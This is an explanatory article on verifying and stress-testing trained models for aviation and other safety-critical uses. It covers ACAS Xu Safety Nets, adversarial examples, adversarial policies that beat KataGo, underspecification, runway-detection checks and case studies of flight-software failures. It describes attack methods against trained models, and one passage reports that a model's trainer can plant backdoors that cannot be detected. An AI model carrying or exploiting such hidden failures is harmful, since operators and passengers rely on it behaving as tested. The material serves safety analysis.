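Engineers who have a table of right answers can store the table's answer wherever the network is or might be wrong, instead of proving that the network is right everywhere. The corrected networks in the first section work this way. Researchers call the combination of network and stored answers a Safety Net. The system checks the stored answers first and runs the network only if the current encounter is not among them. A poor network needs more stored answers than a good one, but the combined system is just as accurate with either.

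Mathieu Damour and colleagues introduced the method for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's team divided the input space into boxes, using the table's own values as boundaries. For each box, they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give there was consistent with the table. They settled many of the boxes with a fast tool that calculates bounds, and used slower tools, including Reluplex, on the rest. Any box still without a proof went into the store. To keep the work manageable, the team fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. Their two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and the stored entries for these networks took up 162 and 39 kilobytes.

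Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), published their larger trial in August 2026. They checked every grid point, about 2.2 million in the simplified horizontal system and 36.5 million in the vertical one, but did not prove anything about boxes. The best networks were right at more than 97% of the points in both systems and had three to five hidden layers, each with about 50 to 100 units. Training the smaller networks to pick only the winning advisory, instead of reproducing every score, typically reduced the share of stored entries at least tenfold. Each answer took less than 0.05 milliseconds on a workstation, and ACAS X needs only one a second.

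The two approaches give different guarantees. A check of the grid points x = 0 and x = 1 finds no error in the three-unit network, so the system stores nothing. The DLR system would still avoid the error around x = 0.5 because it rounds every encounter to a grid point before using the network. A proof attempt over the whole box from 0 to 1 would fail, so the system would store the box. The network could then safely receive unrounded inputs, because the stored entry would override its output wherever it might be wrong.

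Rounding also makes the intruder's position less accurate. The horizontal system has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, about 9 degrees apart, so the rounded bearing can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that is a position error of about 1,600 feet. The output always matches the table, but it may match the entry for a noticeably different encounter. Box-wise proof avoids this, but designers must first decide what the right answer is between grid points, where the table has no entries. They may prefer the nearest point's advisory or a blend of the scores around it. An advantage of checking grid points over proof is that, if engineers run the check on the same hardware and software that will fly, the results already include any rounding errors in the arithmetic.

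Whether the Safety Nets save much memory is less clear. These are the sizes in MiB (1 MiB is 1,048,576 bytes):

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3.22 | 1.44 |
| Stored entries | 1.54 | 221.40 |
| Total | 4.76 | 222.83 |
| Plain table at one byte per grid point | 2.05 | 34.8 |

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4,096 MiB that a full ACAS X table would need, and the totals are about 860 and 18 times smaller. But the simplified systems have far fewer grid points than the full ones. The last row of the table gives the calculated size of a lookup table that stores only the advisory for each grid point of the simplified systems. In both cases, this lookup table is smaller than the Safety Net and gives the same answers.

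The team estimates that more compact storage would reduce the vertical total to about 20 MiB, smaller than the plain table. However, half a byte is enough to store any one of the nine advisories, so the plain table could itself shrink to about 17 MiB. A Safety Net might do better on the full ACAS Xu, which the team expects to have about 1.2 billion states for each network, but nobody has built one at that scale. So far the trial has shown that the combined system can be exactly right on the grid, but not that it needs a network to do so.

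### Writing a specification for camera images

Without a table, engineers can sometimes still write down part of what they want. The aerospace company Collins supplied the competition with networks that use a series of sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. It asked for proofs that small changes in the readings have little effect on the estimate, that certain shifts move it in the expected direction, and that readings within given ranges produce estimates within given ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. A network could satisfy all these properties and still give poor estimates, but each counterexample shows engineers a definite fault.

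Even partial properties are hard to write for a network that takes camera images, because a condition such as "the aircraft is two metres left of the centreline" does not translate into conditions on pixels. Researchers therefore put a second network, an image generator, in front of the one they want to verify. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading and draws what the camera might see, so the combined network has only a few inputs, each of which an engineer can interpret.

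One set of competition problems uses such a pair to steer a taxiing aircraft. The pair takes four inputs, which are the distance from the centreline, the heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The tools had to prove or disprove that the steering command stays close to a simple formula, which engineers could then use to analyse the aircraft's whole path. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, and the property held in 59 of them.

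In another set, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. It is hard to tell which network caused these, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. The pictures are also only 32 or 64 pixels wide.

A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce. In the taxiing problems, two numbers have to represent every difference in light, weather, runway surface and dirt on the lens. If the generator was trained on pictures of a dry runway, the proof may not cover the same runway after rain, when puddles reflect the lights. Extending the guarantee to the real camera would require showing that every image the camera could take is close enough to one that the generator can produce. No one knows how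 to specify the set of images the camera could take.

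## Experiments that search trained models for hidden failures

People can often recognise a bad failure even when they cannot write the specification that it violates. Researchers have therefore searched for inputs that cause failures in models with excellent average results. A single clear failure shows that the model has a fault, so the inputs don't need to be representative, as they would in a test that estimates a failure rate.

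### Small changes to pictures

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures too slightly for people to notice, but an image classifier that had recognised the originals got the altered copies wrong. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph that a network had labelled "panda" with 58% confidence, and the network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

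A simplified model shows why random testing almost never finds these inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the n numbers in an image, every weight has size w, and each number may change by up to ε. Changes with random signs mostly cancel and typically move the score by about εw√n. If every change has the sign that raises the score, the score rises by εwn, which is √n times as much. A one-megapixel colour image has three million numbers, so the effect is about 1,700 times as large. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow's team found the approximation good enough to build attacks from it.

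Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks learn patterns that predict the right label but that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

An attacker would need access to the connection between an aircraft's camera and its computer to adjust every pixel. Printed stickers have fooled some classifiers without such access, but pixel-level attacks are weak evidence about the images a camera will capture on a normal approach.

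### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Attackers of the Go program KataGo could only make legal moves. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its network learned from games the program played against itself, and the program searches possible continuations before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used the network to predict KataGo's replies.

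The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The team then added a handwritten rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

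When the team repeated the training against the patched version, it produced a completely different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to play much better than the best humans. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games with 10 million search steps per move, which take over an hour on a high-end home computer.

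The adversary loses to amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game, and often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. An operator watching that estimate would have had almost no warning.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, they won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since repeated the attack on KataGo and four other programs.

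KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness in those three years, even though a person could trigger one of them almost at will once it was known.

### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with a modest amount of search. After further training, the adversary began winning again.

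Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. One was to train an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which works up from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. These are the results of both studies, with one figure from the second team's summary, *Beyond the Board*:

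| Version attacked | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
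| May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, as the 4% shows. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but protection against one kind of ring did not carry over to others. The successful rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them, though people find them all about equally easy to counter. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so working through every variation this way would require a lot of computing.

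In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare when the program plays itself, so the network gets too few examples to learn them well. What it learns about ordinary fights between groups doesn't seem to transfer to rings. The "gift" attack has a different cause. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to make a capture in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions makes that capture illegal. The developer found that the network makes the same predictions in these positions whichever version of the rule is in force. The version matters in fewer than 0.1% of positions, and the developer's best guess is that the network never learned these exceptions.

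A programmer can write a correct test for a surrounded group in a few lines of code that collect all the connected stones and check whether any of them touches an empty point. A reviewer can see that the test works for groups of any shape, so rings need no special attention. But nobody has written a program by hand that plays as well as KataGo. The passing weakness was easy to repair because the team could state the remedy as a rule and add it outside the network. There is no similar rule for judging every fight around a ring.

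KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Shin was not confident he could repeat the win consistently, even with that advantage.

### Equal scores, different networks

Two networks can have the same test score and different hidden failures. Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline in two ways, from the painted markings (p) and from the edge lights (l), and combines them:

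estimate = w·p + (1 − w)·l.

If both give the true distance in every training and test image, a network with any value of w scores perfectly, so the usual test cannot distinguish one value from another. The value that training produces may depend on the random starting weights. If snow then hides the paint, so that p is 0 while the aircraft is 4 metres off the centreline, a network with w = 0.1 estimates 3.6 metres and one with w = 0.9 estimates 0.4 metres.

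D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models with similar scores on ordinary tests can perform differently on unfamiliar data. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Each copy classified about 76% of ordinary test images correctly. On pixelated images, average accuracy fell to about 20% and varied many times more between copies than on ordinary images. The team found similar effects in medical models. Networks that graded eye disease from retinal photographs had similar scores on camera types in the training data but differed more on a type that was missing from it.

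A stress test of one network gives little information about a retrained version, even if the training data and the ordinary test score are the same.

Voting among the copies would help little here, because two classifiers that each get 80% of pixelated images wrong must both be wrong on at least 60% of them.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Unlike image classifiers, language models usually generate text with some randomness, so they can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

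*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, and with repeated tries they could solve every family. But when a model had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

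Much of that fall follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The lower score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate an additional weakness, but it is more useful for any job that takes several correct steps. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text.

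These percentages aren't failure rates for everyday use. The team built each family from a seed question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. The team chose the questions in May and June 2026, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release in November. Google is now collecting everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This will keep the exam difficult, but a steady score could then hide real improvement.

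### Runways, tilted cameras and sunlit roofs

Recent work on aircraft cameras offers more ways to find or contain perception failures than measurements of how often they happen, partly because a landing system has several stages. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a typical system, in which a network proposes possible runways in the image, each with a confidence score and a set of key points. The system keeps the proposal with the highest score, then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the key points and the runway's known coordinates.

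The middle step can turn a small change in the network's scores into a large change in the calculated position. Suppose the network gives the correct runway a score of 0.61 and a nearby taxiway 0.58. A slight tilt of the camera might reverse their order, and the calculated position would jump even though each score had barely changed. A robustness test of the network alone could miss this jump.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) also warns that errors in detecting the runway cause errors in the aircraft's estimated position. It uses conformal prediction, which adds a margin to the network's output based on past errors. For example, engineers could take 999 new images, measure how far each predicted box would have to grow to contain the whole runway, and choose the 900th smallest value. Boxes enlarged by that amount will contain the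 whole runway in at least 90% of future images on average, if those images come from the same conditions.

A network's own estimate of its uncertainty has the same limitation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to locate runway features and estimate the uncertainty of each location. The estimates were accurate on the test data, but the researchers, from Stanford and Airbus, warn that on unfamiliar scenes the network can assign very low uncertainty to locations that are badly wrong. They therefore added a check, adapted from satellite navigation, that rejects a set of predicted points if the known runway could not look that way from any camera position.

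The check depends on having more measurements than unknowns. Four runway corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two coordinates are left to reveal an inconsistency. If one corner is far out of place, the corners usually form a shape that the runway could not have from any viewpoint, and the system rejects it. But if the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, all four are consistent with each other, and the check accepts a position that is wrong by the distance between the runways.

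Valentin and colleagues tested their system on LARD, a public collection of runway images. Most of its original images are synthetic views made from Google Earth, which generally shows the ground in cloudless daylight. Good results on such images are weak evidence of how well a system works at night or in snow. *LARD 2.0* (2026) extends the collection and adds a benchmark for comparing systems.

In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues, working with Boeing, used a simulator to search for failures in an experimental network that steers an aircraft along a runway. They varied conditions such as the time of day, the clouds and the starting position, and found cases in which the aircraft left the runway. Retraining the network on images from a wider range of conditions removed several kinds of failure.

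*Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments* (2026) compares several ways for a simulated drone to find its landing marker in a city. A learned controller and a zigzag search made more false detections in poor visibility, but a spiral search made more in clear weather, possibly because it kept passing sunlit surfaces that looked like the marker. Although the effects of weather were modest, a tester who concentrated on fog would have missed the spiral search's main problem.

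### Failures that someone plants

All these searches were for accidental failures. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that whoever trains a network can plant a failure that no one can feasibly find by examining the network, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe.

Source-code review gives a better chance of catching sabotage. If a flight-control program behaves differently at exactly 173.2 knots, a reviewer can ask which requirement specifies that speed, and traceability rules require the developers to answer. But reviewers miss faults, especially well-disguised ones. Ken Thompson also showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler can insert a failure that appears nowhere in the source code. Engineers can counter this by examining the machine code or, as the seL4 team did, proving that it matches the source. A buyer who distrusts a neural network's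 supplier has to control the training instead.

### From existence to frequency

A successful search finds an input that the model handles wrongly, but it doesn't show how often that input will occur. Failures found this way therefore don't contradict a low failure rate measured on typical inputs. For example, the Go program KataGo could be vulnerable to ring-shaped groups of stones and still lose very few ordinary games because of them.

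But finding a failure can make its frequency easier to estimate. Once engineers know that a network depends on painted markings, they can use weather records to estimate how often snow hides the paint. As with the flooded underpass, this estimate is only a minimum for the total failure rate.

A low failure rate also lasts only as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. Suppose KataGo loses one ordinary game in 10,000 because of the ring weakness. Against an opponent who knows the attack and wins 97% of the time, the same network fails 9,700 times as often. This is the main reply to the objection that these experiments are artificial, and it is strongest for systems that people have a reason to attack.

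Most aircraft functions have no opponent. A pilot on a converging course is normally trying to avoid a collision too, and nobody controls the clouds that a camera sees. For these functions, an attacker's win rate greatly overstates the danger in normal service. But the environment can also make a rare input common. If snow hides the runway markings on one landing in 10,000 worldwide but on one in five at a northern airport in January, an airline that starts flying there in January will find the markings hidden on those landings 2,000 times as often as the worldwide average.

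Software can have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a planning program compares thousands of routes and picks the one that a network rates as safest. If the network badly underestimates the risk of a few routes, the planner will tend to choose those. A test on randomly chosen routes would rarely include those routes.

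## Accidents and incidents caused by conventional flight software

A new environment can also expose a hidden failure in a handwritten program. The European satellite launcher Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, while running navigation code that had worked on Ariane 4.

### Ariane 5: code that suited another rocket

In July 1996, an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket to its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. One routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew too large for the 16-bit format. No code handled the resulting error, and the unit shut down. Its identical backup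 had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The routine aligned the system on the launch pad and did nothing useful after lift-off. Ariane 4's designers had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown halted late could restart quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature but kept the code.

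The programmers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values could never get large enough to overflow, which was true on Ariane 4. The requirements for the reused unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody tested the unit against it. The full-system simulations used software stand-ins for the real units. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the flight's trajectory and reproduced the failure.

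The Ariane 5 inquiry board blamed "specification and design errors". A range analysis like Astrée's would have flagged the conversion, but only if run with Ariane 5's speeds. With Ariane 4's speeds, it could have passed the code as safe.

### Qantas 72: a gap in a filter

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice while cruising towards Perth. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report in 2011.

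The A330 has three units that supply its flight-control computers with measurements such as altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One unit began sending brief false values, probably because it attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. The computers could then receive an altitude labeled as an angle of attack of about 50 degrees.

The flight-control computers had a filter for bad data. They normally used the average of two angle-of-attack readings and compared each with the median of all three. If one reading was too far from the median, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If it stayed too far off for more than a second, they stopped using that source. Otherwise, they returned to the live readings when the 1.2 seconds ended. If a second false spike was present at that moment, the filter did not catch it. The computers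 then responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down.

The filter could handle a single spike or a lasting fault. During development in the early 1990s, Airbus had not identified the case of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart in its safety assessment, so no requirement or test covered it. The bureau located the limitation in the algorithm, so even a perfect implementation could produce the dive.

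The bureau never found out what triggered the unit's fault. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist who advised the investigation, suspects a particle strike. In the Space.com article *Struck by a cosmic ray*, he calls it surprising that the question was left open.

### MCAS: requirements that trusted one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, these engines generate extra lift, which makes it too easy for the pilot to raise the nose even higher. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensates by tilting the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

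On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a replacement angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees too high. MCAS, which used only that sensor, pushed the nose down, stopped when the pilots trimmed it back up, and started again five seconds after they released the trim switch. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

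The MCAS code met its requirements, although CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* attributes the two crashes to "defective software". Boeing had specified that MCAS would use one sensor and could activate repeatedly. During development, it had also raised the largest single stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and removed a second trigger condition so that MCAS would work at low speeds.

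Boeing made the error in its safety assessment, before the software was checked. The assessment graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic, because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement and counter it within seconds. Boeing tested that assumption in a simulator, but according to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that caused the movement. In the real flights, that failure also set off a stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude alerts. Any test based on the requirements, at any design assurance level, would have confirmed that MCAS relied on one sensor, as specified.

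Boeing's repair makes MCAS compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that existing MAX aircraft must have further protection against false angle-of-attack data by October 2029.

### The A320 that pitched down in clear air

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 with 124 people on board, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air between Cancún and Newark when its nose dropped. The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

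Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) turn pilot or autopilot commands into movements of the control surfaces. The BEA says the upset probably occurred as control passed from one ELAC to the other. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) quotes JetBlue's defect report, which identified the second ELAC as the cause.

Four weeks later, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) warned operators that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions on the same computer type were not affected. Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, and EASA and the FAA made the change compulsory the same day. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft (ch-aviation,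 *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*), and the work took about three hours on each. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported soon afterwards that fewer than 100 still needed it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 US-registered aircraft, about 550 of which might need the change, at a labour cost of $255 each.

Software can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. A high-energy particle can flip a bit whatever program is running, but the program determines how much harm the flip does. A corrupted value lasts at most a fiftieth of a second if the program recalculates it 50 times a second, but it can last for the rest of the flight if the program calculates it once and stores it.

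*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how programmers can protect against corrupted data. Dewi Daniels, who co-wrote DO-178C, worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380. His team kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the other two. Daniels says his guess is that L104 added a function that lacked this kind of protection and that the other computer channels did not cross-check.

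Airbus has not explained how L104 passed its checks. Ordinary requirements-based tests run on healthy hardware, so they reveal a weakness to flipped bits only if testers deliberately corrupt the memory. Regulators knew about the hazard, since EASA has published guidance on it and had required the A380 team to protect its software. Engineers discussing the case in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, were astonished that further development had made a sound system worse. They quoted Thales, which makes the ELAC, as telling Reuters that the function in question depended on software Thales was not responsible for.

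EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive on 22 July 2026. It still bans L104 in the affected aircraft but lets airlines install other approved versions as well as L103+. It also requires changes to flight manuals.

### Was it radiation?

There was no solar storm on the day of the flight, although NPR's *Airbus calls for 'immediate' software upgrade to A320 aircraft* (2025) reported that Airbus told the press "intense solar radiation" might corrupt flight-control data. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Dyer and his colleague Keith Ryden said that the aircraft would have met only the normal radiation for its altitude. The big increase came on 11 November, when radiation reached almost ten times the normal level. Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, checked X-ray, particle and magnetic data for the days before the flight and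 found the period abnormally quiet.

Dyer thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more likely cause. Such particles reach cruising altitude all the time, so a quiet Sun is no evidence against a flipped bit. If solar storms multiplied the rate of flips by ten for one day a year, the other 364 days would still produce 97% of the flips (364 of every 374).

The official documents are more cautious than Airbus's alert. The NTSB's preliminary report, which the independent site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, names "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor and attributes that assessment to Airbus. Neither the report nor the July directive, which refers to a malfunction of the computer, mentions radiation. A separate EASA notice says a software update introduced the susceptibility. The evidence for a weakness in L104 is therefore stronger than the evidence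 that a particle triggered it on this flight. The investigators also sent other components to the manufacturers for testing, and the NTSB has not published a final report.

### The 737's missing guidance after a go-around

In September 2026 the FAA was reviewing a fault in the 737 MAX's flight management computer, which calculates the route and feeds it to the autopilot. The fault can appear after a go-around, when pilots abandon a landing and climb away. If they were flying a precision approach on autopilot before the go-around and then change the programmed route, the computer's vertical navigation can disconnect. The Iranian news site Tabnak reports a narrower trigger, an instruction to fly directly to a waypoint that is not part of the approach. The autopilot keeps working, but the pilots have to manage the descent with less automation at one of the busiest moments of a flight.

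The fault affects versions 14 and 14.1. New aircraft first had version 14.1 in February 2022, according to Boeing slides on the FAA's website. But *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that the fault first surfaced in service in November 2024, at the Canadian airline WestJet. CBS News reports that Boeing decided in February 2025 that the fault was not a safety issue, then reopened the question in 2026 after hearing more from operators.

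An FAA panel agreed on 2 October that there was no safety concern, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear. American Machinist's *FAA Finds No Risk with 737 MAX Software* adds that no airline is known to have reported an adverse incident. A bulletin the next day extended the FAA's advice to older 737s with the same software but required no changes. On 20 October, the FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, whose approval the review had held up. Boeing originally promised to deliver a permanent fix in 2028 and says it is trying to do so sooner.

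Boeing and the FAA have described the symptom but not the faulty step, so the case can't yet be classified as a coding error or a missing requirement. The case does show that when regulators accept a known fault, pilots get a procedure and the code can stay unchanged for years. Ostrower reports that several US airlines had avoided the new versions for years because of this and other glitches, and kept software that was nearly a decade old.

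### Do serious failures come mostly from requirements?

Safety engineers often attribute dangerous software errors to requirements more than to coding, and the best-known evidence comes from spacecraft. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory classified 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo probes. The safety-related errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system; few were coding mistakes within a single module.

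But the errors Lutz studied were found in integration and system testing, before launch, after programmers had tested the modules separately and removed many of the slips. A 2004 study by Lutz and Ines Carmen Mikulski partly answers this objection. They examined nearly 200 safety-critical anomalies that occurred on seven spacecraft during operation, and found that these often revealed requirements nobody had written down.

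In *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. It attributed 15 to the specification, seven to changes made after the system entered service, five to design and implementation, and the rest to installation, operation or maintenance. The incidents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the share due to specifications could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 61%.

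NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because ground software produced thruster data in pound-force seconds instead of the newton seconds that the interface specification required. In 2005, a software error on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 let a navigation unit use an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier, and the aircraft pitched up sharply.

The classification also depends on who is judging. Someone who thinks that no program should crash on a large number would call Ariane 5's unprotected conversion a coding error, but the inquiry board could equally attribute the failure to a specification that left out the trajectory. The 787's 248-day counter can also be classified either way.

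The claim is still probably right for certified flight software. Qantas 72 and MCAS fit it well, and Moy and Ledinot's account of software already in service is consistent with it. But the claim describes the faults that remain after checking, which may not be the ones people make most often. Suppose a project starts with 100 coding faults and 20 requirements faults. If its checks remove 99% of the coding faults and half of the requirements faults, one coding fault and ten requirements faults remain. The share due to requirements rises from 17% to 91%, largely because the checks removed almost all the coding faults.

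If engineers had replaced the MCAS program with a trained model built to Boeing's original requirements, the model would have relied on the same single sensor. They would also have lost the line-by-line checks that keep coding faults rare.

### The flights nobody investigates

Jet airliners fly roughly 60 million hours a year. If a failure occurred across all of them at the target rate of once per billion flight hours, it would cause an accident about once every 17 years. We therefore can't tell from a handful of accident reports whether a type of software meets that target.

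Service records can sometimes show that a system fails far more often than permitted. By March 2019, the 737 MAX had made about 500,000 flights, totaling perhaps 1.25 million hours, and MCAS had played a central role in two crashes. That is more than a thousand times the permitted rate. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nothing changed, according to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee.

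The rate of events like the Qantas dive is much harder to estimate, because there was only one in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. That record is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 5 million hours or as low as one in 1.1 billion.

Investigators also seldom see failures that a backup or a pilot handled. The Australian bureau knew of two other flights on which the same model of data unit had sent false spikes. Neither aircraft dived, and without the injuries on flight 72, those flights might have received little attention. Some counts of flipped bits may already exist, because the A380 landing-gear software that Daniels worked on recorded the number of data corruptions in permanent memory. He suspects that such corruptions are quite common at cruising altitude, which would mean that most flight software deals with them without anyone noticing.

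## The service record of trained models on roads and in hospitals

Trained models have done safety-critical work longer and on a larger scale on public roads than anywhere else. In a self-driving car, they typically turn camera, radar and laser data into a list of labelled objects and predict how each will move. Handwritten rules usually decide at least part of what the car does next. Errors can occur in the models or in the rules, and investigators can sometimes tell which were at fault.

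### Uber in Tempe: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not on a crossing. A safety operator sat behind the wheel.

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system first labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

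The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second after such a detection, because false alarms had been making its cars brake erratically. The car was traveling at about 43 mph and hit her at 39 mph. Immediate hard braking could have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 mph.

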